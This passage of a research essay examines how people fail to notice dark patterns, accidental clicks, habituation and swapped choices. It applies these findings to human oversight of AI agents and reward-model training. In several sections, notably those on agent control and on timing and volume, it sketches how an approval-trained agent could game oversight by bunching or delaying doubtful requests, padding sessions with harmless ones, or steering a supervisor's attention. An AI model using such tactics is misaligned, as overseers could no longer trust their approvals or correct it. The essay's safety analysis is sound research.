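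Some people are easier to fool than others. Seaborn and colleagues scored each participant from 0 (undeceived) to 1 (fully deceived), based on which tricks they noticed and when. The scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.92. The usual demographic categories don't seem to explain much of the difference, so a developer probably can't fix the problem by hiring more educated raters.

### Noticing and resisting

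Seaborn and colleagues also recorded what people missed. Participants thought they were testing a new online shop and spoke their thoughts aloud as they used it. The shop contained 25 instances of dark patterns, and on average 58% of participants failed to notice each one. Half of the participants accidentally signed up for a premium membership through a checkbox with tricky wording. Only three noticed the membership fee. Another participant, recalling a request for location data, said, "I pressed it without paying attention to anything."

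Some tricks were easy to spot. Twenty-four people noticed the warnings about low stock, and 23 noticed an extra item in the basket. But when participants noticed a dark pattern, they called it "no big deal" 47% of the time.

*Evaluating the Impact of Dark Patterns*, a small student project by Ellefi, Masoudifard and colleagues, suggests that the tricks people find least manipulative influence them most. The team disguised the shopping site Temu as a shop called TelecomShop and asked 20 people, mostly students, to buy an air fryer. One group used a version with extra dark patterns and the other used one without them. Webcam software tracked where participants looked. People in the first group rated pop-ups as the most manipulative patterns and said that pop-ups influenced them least. They rated misleading discounts and "1 left!" messages as less manipulative and more influential. Across the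 patterns, the correlation between the two ratings was −0.85.

This correlation doesn't show that the tricks people notice are harmless. It compares two sets of opinions about a handful of patterns, from only part of a sample of 20, and people who recognise a trick may not like to admit that it worked on them. The behavioural data are suggestive at best. Nearly half of the participants closed the pop-ups without interacting with them. Some looked for a long time at large discounts, but ordinary bargain hunters would do that too.

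*Dark Patterns*, from the University of Chicago Law School, describes an experiment that provides stronger evidence on awareness. Strahilevitz and three co-authors built a fake video-streaming service and asked more than 1,700 people, matched to the demographics of US adults, to sign up. Signing up involved six privacy choices. The researchers told half of the participants to choose as they normally would, and the other half to protect their privacy as much as possible. Some people saw an ordinary interface. Others faced repeated requests to reconsider, less prominent information, defaults that gave away data, or extra clicks for the private option. Several of these dark patterns led people to give up more privacy, even when they had been told to protect it.

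Having a goal can't help people with information they don't see, but practice might. In *From Awareness to Action*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) built DPTrek, a training platform on which people fall for simulated dark patterns, reflect on what happened and try again. In a controlled experiment with 38 participants, those who used it became better at spotting and handling dark patterns than those who studied ordinary web pages on the subject. However, the participants knew the training was about dark patterns, and people who are looking for tricks behave differently from people who are just shopping.

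Evidence on whether on-screen measures can counter dark patterns is mixed. In *Dark patterns in online shopping*, Sin, Harris and colleagues (2022) tested ways to curb impulse buying in a hypothetical shop and found that they significantly reduced the effect of dark patterns. A summary of their work suggests that any intervention is better than none. Schaffner and colleagues are much less optimistic overall, and their conclusion deserves more weight than the result of one hypothetical shopping task.

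### From shoppers to overseers

None of these people were judging AI outputs. Shoppers mostly want to dismiss a pop-up, whereas paid raters are supposed to read each item. Raters also judge many items in a row, often under time pressure and with little consequence for mistakes. Effect sizes measured on shoppers therefore can't be applied to raters, but some of the mechanisms probably can.

The effect of hidden information should carry over best. Even a conscientious rater can't take account of a line that never appeared on their screen. A model that controls only its text can also hide information this way, but it can't remove or grey out a "refuse" button.

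The effect of visual emphasis is harder to predict. The weak results for cookie banners come from people with settled habits choosing between familiar options, whereas raters often choose between two new answers of similar quality. In the Bradley–Terry model, a rise in acceptance from 61% to 63% corresponds to an increase of about 0.085 points. The same increase would give one of two equally good answers 52% of the votes, but would make almost no difference to an answer that already wins 95% of the time. Bold type and headings might have a similar effect in a chatbot's answer, but applying a figure for grey buttons to them is guesswork.

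In the streaming experiment, telling participants to protect their privacy was not enough, which suggests that developers may not be able to solve the problem just by telling raters to be careful. Raters do have an advantage over those participants, because they can train for the task and receive corrections.

The BeanStocks experiment also differs from rating AI answers because it had a payment page. People who accepted the offer then had to either choose an amount to invest or cancel, and many of those influenced by a dark pattern went no further. Shaming lost much of its effect at this stage, and the roach motel no longer had a statistically significant one. Only the grey button remained clearly effective. The payment page added both a pause and a reminder of the cost, so the experiment doesn't show which of them changed people's minds. A thumbs-up or a choice between two answers usually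 has neither, since the first click is final and the rater spends no money.

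## Accidental clicks, swipes and shakes counted as consent

When the first click is final, it matters a great deal whether the person meant to make it. The experiments on cookie banners and BeanStocks can't show whether people pressed the button they were aiming for, because they recorded only which button people pressed.

### Why the hand makes mistakes

After a person decides to tap, the finger takes time to reach the screen. If the screen changes early in the movement, the person can stop, but stopping also takes time. In laboratory tests, adults typically need 200 to 250 milliseconds to cancel a keypress they have already started to prepare. If a button moves when less time than that remains, the finger lands on whatever has taken its place.

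Suppose a late search result pushes a button down the page at a random moment in the ten seconds before someone taps. The chance that the shift falls in the last 0.2 seconds is 2%. If a system could predict the tap well enough to place the shift somewhere in the last half-second, the chance would be 40%. Badly timed changes are therefore a nuisance, while well-timed ones could be a reliable way to collect clicks. (In one laboratory task on response inhibition, an AI system did learn to arrange the trials so that people pressed when they should have held back.)

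Small targets cause misses even on a screen that stays still. The psychologist Paul Fitts found in 1954 that the time people need to hit a target depends on its distance and its width. In the form that interface researchers mostly use, Fitts's law is

time = a + b × log₂(distance / width + 1)

where a and b are constants for the person and the device. Take a thumb 60 mm away from a button. If the button is 10 mm wide, the logarithm is 2.8, and if it is 3 mm wide, the logarithm is 4.4. With b at 0.15 seconds, a plausible value, the smaller button needs about a quarter of a second more.

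People in a hurry may not spend that quarter-second. Researchers usually apply the law at a pace where about 4% of attempts miss. If landing points scatter in a bell curve, a 4% miss rate on the 10 mm button implies a standard deviation of 2.4 mm. Someone who aims at the 3 mm button just as quickly, with the same scatter, will miss it 54% of the time, counting only misses to the left and right. If an advert surrounds the button, as in the tiny close button example that Li and colleagues collected, more than half of these attempts to close the advert will open it.

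The touchscreen registers where and when a finger lands, and the software assigns the touch to whatever is at that spot. If someone trying to dismiss an advert touches the advert itself, the log records a click but not the attempt to dismiss it.

### Shake to open

Chinese phone apps make money from this kind of error. Many free apps show a full-screen advert for about five seconds when they start. In a "shake to open" advert, shaking the phone works like tapping the screen and opens a shop or another app. The advertising software reads the phone's accelerometer, which measures acceleration, and its gyroscope, which measures rotation. When the readings pass a threshold, the software registers a click.

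爱范儿's *苹果终于对「摇一摇」广告动手了！* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, traces the spread of shake adverts to 2021. That year the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology cracked down on launch adverts with tiny "skip" buttons and on full-screen text that lured people into tapping. Companies still judged launch adverts by how many people they sent to the advertiser, so they turned to shaking as another way to get clicks. Apps needed the user's permission to use the camera, microphone or location, but not to read the motion sensors. By the November shopping festival, nearly every major app had adopted shake adverts.

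ByteDance's advertising network, known abroad as Pangle and in China as 穿山甲, offers the shake as an option that app developers can switch on. 穿山甲's *信息流自渲染摇一摇功能说明* (2022), a help page for those developers, reports that in the network's own experiments, adding the shake to adverts inside a feed (not launch adverts) raised revenue per thousand showings by more than 27%. The same page warns developers to display a shake prompt, because otherwise people who happen to shake the phone will still trigger a click. The software has some filters, but they check the advert's position, not whether the person meant to click. It counts a shake only while the whole advert is on display, and if several adverts are visible, only the one nearest the centre gets the click.

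The 27% is a company's figure for its own product, and it doesn't separate people who shook the phone on purpose from people who stumbled. People click on about 0.35% of display adverts, according to a HubSpot estimate reported by Quartz. If the price of a click stays the same, 27% more revenue from that base means about one extra click per 1,000 showings, so one accidental jolt per 1,000 showings would account for the whole gain. By the formula used earlier for approval rates, an experimenter would need roughly 70,000 showings of each version to detect the difference, a small number for a large advertising network.

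Because so few people click on adverts out of interest, even a low rate of accidents can produce most of the clicks a system is trained on. Suppose that 35 people in 10,000 click because they are interested, and that 1% of the rest set off the advert with an accidental jolt. The log will contain about 135 clicks, of which about 100 are accidents.

Some app companies have made the trigger more sensitive to increase redirects and advertising income, according to Wei Ran, the chief engineer of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). 半岛网's *半岛聚焦｜开屏广告“摇一摇”乱跳转？* (2026), which quotes Wei, also quotes an employee of a well-known platform who said that the shake prompt usually sits at the bottom of the screen, mostly in white, where users hardly notice it. The consultant Sang Yuan told a state science newspaper that companies often pass off accidental touches as "high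 conversion" when advertisers pay by the click (崔, *热点回应丨一晃就跳，一点就开*, 2026).

崔 relays a social media post by a driver who opened a navigation app by voice near a motorway slip road in heavy rain. A slight bump set off an advert, a shopping page replaced the map, and the driver nearly had an accident while trying to close it. 爱范儿 points out that reaching for the "skip" button can shake the phone enough to open the advert, in which case the system records a refusal as consent.

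### How hard is a deliberate shake?

The industry has tried to set criteria that distinguish a deliberate shake from an accidental one. Lv (2023), in *Apple Is Reported to Ban Motion Detection That Triggers Ads*, reports that the ministry's CAICT worked out criteria with Huawei, Alibaba and other companies in December 2022. The phone should accelerate by at least 15 metres per second squared and turn by at least 35 degrees, and the movement should last at least three seconds. 看看新闻's *iOS“史诗级更新”发布，可以禁止摇一摇跳转广告了* (2026) gives the same numbers but describes them as reference values and dates the standard to 2023.

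The three tests are not equally strict. Lifting a phone from a table to read it can easily turn it by more than 35 degrees. The acceleration test depends on how the software treats gravity, since an accelerometer at rest reads 9.8 m/s². If gravity counts towards the 15 m/s², a jolt of 5.2 m/s² in the right direction is enough. The duration test is much harder to pass by accident, because a bump or a stumble ends well within three seconds. But a launch advert lasts only about five seconds, so a person would have to shake the phone for most of it. Few people would do that even on purpose, so an advert that required a shake to pass all three tests would probably earn very little from shakes.

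In practice, apps ignored the three-second duration. When 爱范儿 tested several of the worst offenders in October 2026, an ordinary lift of the hand opened the shopping app Taobao in less than half a second. Sang's account is somewhat different. He says the standards lack hard limits on sensitivity and apps set the trigger at the edge of what is permitted, where walking is just enough to set it off. That can be true of the acceleration threshold but not of the duration, because no single step lasts three seconds.

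TC260, China's standards committee for cybersecurity, issued a guide to shake adverts on 22 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. MLex's *China's TC260 sets new safety thresholds for mobile 'shake' ads* (2025) reports that advertising software must be calibrated so that walking, riding or merely handling the phone does not open an advert. Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Safety Requirements for Triggering Shake-to-Open Ads* (2025) counts eight requirements, including a prominent icon, animation or text that shows the action and a clear notice of what may follow. A rule that specifies the outcome is harder to game than a numerical threshold, but it has to be tested on people who are walking and riding.

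In June 2026, ahead of another shopping festival, the ministry ordered internet platforms and device makers to curb misleading adverts, including those with oversensitive shake triggers. Companies had to review their current and planned formats. MLex's *China targets misleading app ads ahead of online shopping festival* (2026) lists warnings, public notices and removal of apps among the possible penalties. Xinhua's *市场最前沿丨撤下“摇一摇” App开屏广告乱象整治持续推进* (周, 2026) reported that several apps had withdrawn their shake adverts by the end of the month. A complaints site still listed more than 2,600 complaints about shake adverts. In September, 崔 reported that the ministry had named 26 more apps and software kits for violations, mainly windows that people could not close or that lured them into redirects.

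In October 2026, Apple began letting iPhone users with mainland Chinese accounts block chosen apps from using the motion sensors. After 爱范儿 switched this on, violent shaking had no effect in most of the apps it tested. Some stopped showing the shake prompt and showed static adverts instead. Baidu's storage app still redirected on rare occasions, and the testers suspected that it also used another trigger. A blocked app loses the sensors altogether, which can disable a map's compass or a fitness app's counter. Some Android phones avoid this by blocking the sensors only while the app is starting.

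### The hair on the screen

In 2017, the Chinese shoe company Kaiwei Ni ran an Instagram advert with a picture of a stray hair across it. People who tried to brush the hair away swiped up, which opened the company's website. Tubefilter reported that Instagram removed the advert and barred the account from advertising again. Quartz reported that the advert ran on Snapchat, where a swipe had the same effect and counted as a click-through, but Instagram's spokesperson confirmed that it ran on Instagram. Nobody has published how many people it fooled.

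People mistook the hair in the advert for a real one and made the right movement to remove it, so the error was in perception, not movement. The swipe registered as a click because the gesture for wiping a screen was also the gesture for "show me more". A stricter threshold for swipes would not have helped, since these swipes were deliberate and probably firm. To find such a trick, an optimiser would need to produce an image that people mistake for a physical object and place it where the natural response to that object counts as a yes. Blind variation would take a very long time to find that combination, but a model that has learned from human jokes and advertising could find it much sooner.

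### A warning buzz after "No"

A phone can also act on the user's hand by vibrating. In *Dark Haptics*, Tang, Venkatraj and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people at three university locations to fill in a survey about an invented campus networking platform. The phone was in a custom case with a strong vibration motor. The last three questions were meant to be intrusive, and for half of the participants, answering "No" to any of them set off three hard pulses lasting 1.1 seconds. Three people in this group answered "Yes" to all three questions and never felt the pulses, which left 17 who did.

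Three of the 17 switched from "No" to "Yes" on the question about receiving a monthly newsletter by email, raising acceptance from 1 to 4. Acceptance did not change on the other two questions, which asked about recommending the service and sharing an email address. In the control group of 20, which had no alarming vibration, acceptance of the newsletter rose from 4 to 5.

This is very weak evidence that vibration changes answers. Sixteen people in each group first refused the newsletter, and four of those 32 later accepted it, three of them in the vibration group. If vibration had no effect, three or more of the four would be in that group by chance about 30% of the time. Leaving out the three people who always said "Yes" also makes the groups harder to compare. With them included, both groups started at 4 acceptances out of 20, and the vibration group finished at 7 and the control group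 at 5. A researcher was present throughout, and the vibrations were audible.

The interviews are more informative than the counts. Participants took the pulses for an error message, and one described feeling "like I chose the wrong answer". The pulses were therefore closer to false information than to a cause of slips, because they gave people a reason to reconsider. But two participants said the buzz made them want to refuse even more, and another kept choosing "No" to feel it again. An optimiser would have difficulty exploiting this effect because it pushes people in opposite directions.

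### Who loses from an accidental click

An advertising network can often recognise accidents from what people do next, since someone who leaves the advertiser's page within a second probably did not mean to open it. But a network paid per click loses income when it discards such visits, at least until advertisers notice that they are paying for accidental visits. Quartz describes even a tricked swipe as a partial success for the advertiser, which suggests that some advertisers also prefer a higher count to an accurate one.

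A developer who trains an AI system on approvals has better incentives than the apps did, because a false approval makes the product worse and earns the developer nothing. The developer is like an advertiser who wants buyers but gets accidental clicks. This is a reason to expect AI companies to filter out accidental approvals more willingly than the apps did, provided that they look for them. It applies less to a company that reports acceptance rates to investors or uses them to choose between versions of its system.

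### What an AI agent controls

An agent that only writes text can't use most of the tricks in these cases. A model that builds its own interface can place small buttons close together, draw a fake hair on the screen and, on many Android phones, make a web page vibrate.

Even a text-only agent has some control over the timing of its requests. A coding agent asks for permission when it reaches a command that needs it, and it can issue several such commands in quick succession. If the prompts appear in the same place and accept the same key, a person who presses "allow" twice may answer the second request before reading it. If requests that closely follow another are approved more often, and the developer rewards approvals, training could make bunched requests more common even though the agent can't see the person's hands. This is possible, but there is no direct evidence for it. In the shake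 adverts, companies chose the trick and set the thresholds, whereas here a model would have to find the trick itself.

Accidental approvals also matter when nobody trains on them, because a single one is enough to let an agent delete a folder. If an overseer means to refuse 20 requests a day but mistakenly approves 1% of them, the agent gets an unintended permission about every five days.

Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, learns from which suggestions programmers accept, and it chooses when to show them. It also reads the code, so it could in principle learn where programmers are about to press the Tab key to indent a line. Suppose that 30% of them do so at certain places, and the suggestion appears too late for them to stop, so they accept it by accident. Under Cursor's simplified reward, any suggestion shown there earns 0.30 − 0.25 = +0.05 on average, even if it is useless and everyone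 else rejects it. Editors that indent automatically make such places rarer, and Cursor reported that the number of suggestions fell, whereas widespread exploitation would have raised it. Cursor could check directly by comparing how often programmers undo an accepted suggestion within a second or two at places where they usually indent with how often they do so elsewhere.

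## Habit, fatigue and unnoticed changes in people who review many outputs

Someone who has answered forty requests since lunch may deliberately press "allow" on the next one without knowing what it says. As with an accidental tap, the person has then approved something without judging it.

Habituation is one cause. In the usual psychological account, the brain forms a mental model of a prompt when it first appears and compares later prompts with that model, without the person noticing. When the match is close, the person looks less at the prompt and relies more on the mental model. Tiredness reduces attention to everything, including new things. With over-trust, the person decides not to check because they believe the agent is reliable. That belief is a reason, even if a poor one, so over-trust does not count as a low-level weakness.

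Researchers can help tell these causes apart by looking at what restores attention. A prompt that looks new will get the attention of someone who has got used to the old one, but it does little for someone who is exhausted. A night's sleep cures tiredness and partly reverses habituation, but does not change trust. An obvious mistake by the agent reduces trust. These causes probably occur together in people who supervise AI agents, and few studies have separated them.

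### Repeated security warnings

The best measurements of habituation come from computer security. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, put 15 people in a brain scanner for half an hour a day on five consecutive days. The participants rated the severity of warnings while an eye tracker counted their fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye takes in detail. Each warning appeared four times a day. Twenty always looked the same, and another 20 changed each time, for example by turning red or jiggling. The researchers also mixed in 20 new images each day. Tiredness would dull the response to these as well, so comparing them with the repeated warnings isolates habituation.

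The average number of fixations per warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, it fell by about 0.31 with each repeat of an unchanging warning and by about 0.20 with each repeat of a changing one. Overnight, people regained only about half of the attention they had lost over the day's four showings. In another brain-imaging study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that the response of the brain's visual centres dropped dramatically after only the second exposure to a warning.

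People can look less at a warning and still obey it, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on students' own Android phones. Every weekday, the students installed and ranked three apps from an app store that, unknown to them, belonged to the researchers. Before each installation, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos, and students had to pass a quiz on the list first. They saw fewer than five of these screens a day. At the start they refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose screen always looked the same refused 55%, and those whose screen kept changing refused 76%.

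Habituation probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The students also learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app, and some must have grown bored. But both groups had those experiences, so the 21-point difference between them is the part that best fits habituation. (The comparison covers 102 students. Another 32 dropped out early, which may have made the groups slightly different.)

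Getting used to one kind of prompt can also make people pay less attention to others. *The Fog of Warnings* describes three experiments in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings, and suggests that this may happen even to people who can tell the two apart. Vance and colleagues cite an online experiment in which showing a dialogue box more often cut to a third the share of people who immediately noticed a change in its message.

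### How often people approve what an agent asks

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked most users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The two figures may cover different users and kinds of request, so they don't prove that people became more lenient.

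Many users had already stopped seeing some of the prompts. According to the August article, 62% had used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Automatic approval is more common among experienced users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, notes on the same study, puts the share above 40% for users with at least 750 sessions.

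Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. They seem to have kept supervising, but by watching the work and stepping in rather than approving each step. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, cautions that manual approval was the default, so part of the change may reflect users adjusting the settings as they got to know the product. None of these figures measures how the acceptance rate for a single prompt changes with experience.

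Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 people who use coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share for each type of action ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and outside services, so people seem to review riskier actions somewhat more closely.

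Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as the others to often approve some type of action without close review (61% against 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% did this, against 43% of those who didn't know of any. This second gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

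### Why a high approval rate does not prove inattention

If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect overseer approves 97% of them. Leaving aside harmless requests that people refuse,

refusal rate = share of requests that deserve refusal × share of those that people catch

A refusal rate of 3% could mean that 3% of requests are bad and people catch every one, or that 21% are bad and people catch one in seven. The logs alone aren't enough to tell which is true.

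Anthropic argues that because users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, many must be clicking through the permission prompts by reflex. That may be right, but plans are partly a matter of taste, and rejecting one is a normal way to ask for changes. Quick approval can also be sensible, because someone who has already decided that a type of command is safe doesn't need to study it every time. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people consider an action's risk and scope, whether it fits the task, and where the agent is running. They also warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

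Even careful reviewers often have little information to judge by. Most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 user reports, gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains, so rereading the prompt won't make a reviewer less likely to approve it.

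A better way to measure attention is to plant a request that everyone should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command (approving it had no effect). Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

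This is strong evidence of inattention, although the figure may not carry over to real work. The testers had none of their own files at stake, and Anthropic published the result while promoting a system that replaces most human approvals. Tiredness, habituation and growing trust in the agent could each explain the decline over the session. Anthropic also doesn't report randomly assigning how many prompts testers had already seen, so those who reached 50 may simply have been the ones who clicked fastest.

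*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports another experiment, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. They explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for.

### Watching an agent work

Some overseers watch an agent's screen instead of answering a prompt for every step. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this with Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites by looking at the screen and clicking. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of the agent doing eight others. The recordings showed the agent's plan as text in one panel and its actions in another. Each website contained one dark pattern. Participants could pause a recording, or skip it if they disagreed with the agent.

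Supervisors tended to look only where the agent was acting. Four admitted focusing only on the item it selected and missing manipulative claims about other products. Two checked only the browser tab it had opened. Another said "I did not even see other ones" after the agent had picked a product.

Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling, but they inferred it from interviews and did not track anyone's eyes. Their questionnaire adds little evidence. Participants said they had noticed no dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of solo tasks, but with only 176 tasks of each kind, chance could easily produce that gap. The agent had also avoided some of the dark patterns, so there was less to notice.

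Narrower attention did not make the outcomes worse overall. People avoided ten of the 16 dark patterns more often when supervising an agent than when working alone, four equally often and two less often. (The text of the study gives 14 improvements, which seems to include the four ties.) Participants often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and this protected them even from tricks they had not identified.

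By choosing where to act, an agent trained on approvals also directs where its supervisor looks. It could leave a problem in plain view and draw attention away from it by working somewhere else, even without bright colours or control over the interface.

### Swapped choices

Paid raters usually see both answers side by side before they choose, but they can still lose track of their own verdict. People show choice blindness when they don't notice that someone has replaced their recorded choice with the opposite one. In the original experiments, people chose between two faces and then explained their choice, but the experimenters sometimes showed them the face they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time.

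In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026; not the Wu of the developer survey) applied the method to the rating of AI answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed participants one answer as their choice and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected (95% confidence interval about 86% to 94%). Thirty-nine people missed all four.

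One participant chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

The 91% probably overstates how many people failed to notice the swap. In 34.5% of the swap trials, the justification matched the answer the participant had originally chosen, which suggests they remembered it but didn't object. In 21% the justification drew on the substituted answer, and in 35.5% it was too vague to tell. Nine people never objected during the task but described the swaps afterwards. The swaps were also hard to spot, because the second page showed only one answer and many pairs were close. Participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs just 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

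The experiment shows that asking people to explain a choice is a poor way to check whether it was recorded correctly. It doesn't show that 91% of training labels are wrong, because Wu, not an AI system, made the swaps, and did so after participants had made their real choices. A rater who means to pick A but accidentally hits B may well not notice the mistake, even if the next page displays B. An AI system that only writes the answers can't swap them, but one that also controlled the confirmation page could, and few people would object.

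AI judges, models that score or approve outputs in place of a person, have different weaknesses. Wu asked 15 models to pick the better answer in 200 pairs and explain why, then calmly told each one that it had preferred the other answer. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. The models could reread their explanations, which were still in the conversation. When Wu initially asked them for only a choice, without an explanation, four models did significantly worse. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still caught nearly all the false statements.

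Open disagreement was far more effective. Wu correctly told the models which answer they had picked, but said the other was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model switched answers 91.4% of the time, excluding two models because of an error in the experiment's code. A judge that scores outputs without conversation would not face this pressure unless the output itself contained it. All 15 models were well behind the best ones by late 2026, so current judges may behave differently.

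### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect reward models. Starting with about 160,000 pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one, Wu reversed a share of the labels at random and trained two small reward models on the result. Wu measured the strength of the reward signal as the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, on pairs kept out of training. It halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger. Standard accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, barely changed. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels wrong and by 4.5 points with 30% wrong.

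The Bradley–Terry model explains most of this. As in the earlier example of random slips, flipped labels shrink the gap between two scores but still give the better answer the higher score. If a share e of the labels flips, small gaps shrink to about (1 − 2e) times their original size, so they halve at e = 25%, which lies between Wu's two results. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss many bad labels.

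A smaller difference is harmful because other influences on the score now compete with a weaker signal. Its size alone wouldn't matter, since a developer could double all the scores. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of them wrong, so a policy trained on those scores would gain more by writing longer answers. Errors on close pairs, where raters are probably also most likely to make them, did the most damage. With 30% of labels wrong, the smaller model reversed 40% of its original preferences if the errors fell on the closest pairs, and 23% if they fell on the clearest ones.

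Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. When half of the labels were reversed, they contained no information, and the reward model trained on them made picks that were no better than random. But its scores still rose as it chose among more answers, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress.

### What an agent could gain from timing and volume

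An agent that controls only its own requests still decides when and how often to make them. If Anthropic's figures are right, people approve a dangerous command 83% of the time early in a session and 95% of the time after 50 prompts. By the formula used earlier for approval rates, detecting this difference would take about 100 dangerous requests at each stage, compared with 3,200 for the two-point effect of a long request.

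The total gain could still be very small, because most requests are harmless and get approved anyway. If one request in 100 is dangerous, asking late instead of early adds about one approval per 800 requests.

An agent could gain more reward by adding harmless requests even if overseers never became habituated. Each harmless request adds to the score if the developer rewards the number of approvals, and it also helps if the developer rewards the share of requests approved. A dangerous command on its own has an expected approval rate of 83%, but a session that combines it with 49 harmless requests averages over 99% if people approve all the harmless ones. Training could therefore increase the number of requests, and overseers would stop reading them as a side effect.

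An agent could learn to habituate users with early requests only if training credited those requests for later approvals. That can happen if the reward covers the whole session, but not if each request is rewarded only for its own approval. Delaying a doubtful command until after many other requests is easier to learn, because the agent's history shows how many it has already made. The agent could also word a doubtful command like the commands before it, since habituation depends on a close match. It can't learn these strategies from users who have switched off prompts, because it gets no approvals from them. Many of the users in the 290 reports had done so, some because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

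*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models the same trade-off from the overseer's side. In the model, each request tires the reviewer a little, so a safety system that refers more actions to a person can end up less safe than one that refers fewer. The paper calculates this from scored agent actions, without human reviewers.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which tired overseers quickly approve fluent summaries and simplified plans, training treats the approvals as success, and the system produces more output that is easy to skim. The paper argues that this could happen but doesn't test it. It suggests tracking whether an agent's style changes as its user shows signs of fatigue.

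There is no direct evidence that any agent has learned to time or multiply its requests in this way. A developer could test this by training two agents on human approvals, one that chooses when to ask and one whose requests reach people in random order. The developer would then check whether the first agent's doubtful requests drift towards the end of the session. Researchers also still need to measure properly how the number of prompts people have reviewed affects whether they approve a dangerous command. They could do this by planting the same command in people's own projects after a randomly chosen number of prompts.

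## Finding weaknesses by training against a model of the person

An optimiser that tries every trick on real people learns slowly, because a weak effect takes thousands of responses to detect. To speed this up, researchers record how people respond in ordinary conditions, train an AI model to imitate those responses, and use a second system to search the model for weaknesses. After that, they need real people only to check whether the tricks that worked on the model also work on humans.

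Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used this method in three experiments, because training directly on people would have taken too long. Their "learner model", which imitates the person, is a small neural network with a memory. After each choice, it takes in what the person did and what happened, then predicts the next choice. The second system, the "adversary", controls part of the task and learns by reinforcement learning, receiving a reward whenever the simulated person does what the researchers want.

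### Equal rewards, unequal choices

In the first experiment, people choose between a left and a right square 100 times. After each choice they see a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary assigns a reward to the left square, the right square, both, or neither. Its goal is to make people choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it can't reward only the target.

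The task comes from Dan and Loewenstein's *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), and the learner model was trained on their data from 484 people. When the adversary played against 157 new people, those people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from people with no preference.

Equal rewards can produce unequal choices because people see only the outcome of the square they pick. Suppose the adversary can predict that someone is 90% likely to pick the target on 50 of 100 trials and 50% likely on the rest. If it puts all 50 rewards, 25 per square, on the first kind of trial, the person collects on average 22.5 rewards from the target and 2.5 from the other square. On average, they pick the target 70 times and win 32% of the time, and pick the other square 30 times and win 8% of the time. The adversary has hidden the evidence that the squares are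 equal, so preferring the target is quite sensible and isn't a low-level weakness.

The adversary's strategy in simulations was more elaborate. It often began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the simulated person was consistently choosing the target, the adversary placed the other square's rewards when the person would not see them, and it rewarded the target only occasionally to save rewards for later. One simulated person tended to try the other square once and return to the target immediately if there was no reward. The adversary learned to put a reward on the other square just after that person had left it.

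The method needed little human data. According to the supplement by Dezfouli and colleagues, the 484 people made about 48,000 choices, and the network that imitated them had only ten memory units. The researchers simulated 324,000 games, or 32 million choices, to pick the best version of the adversary.

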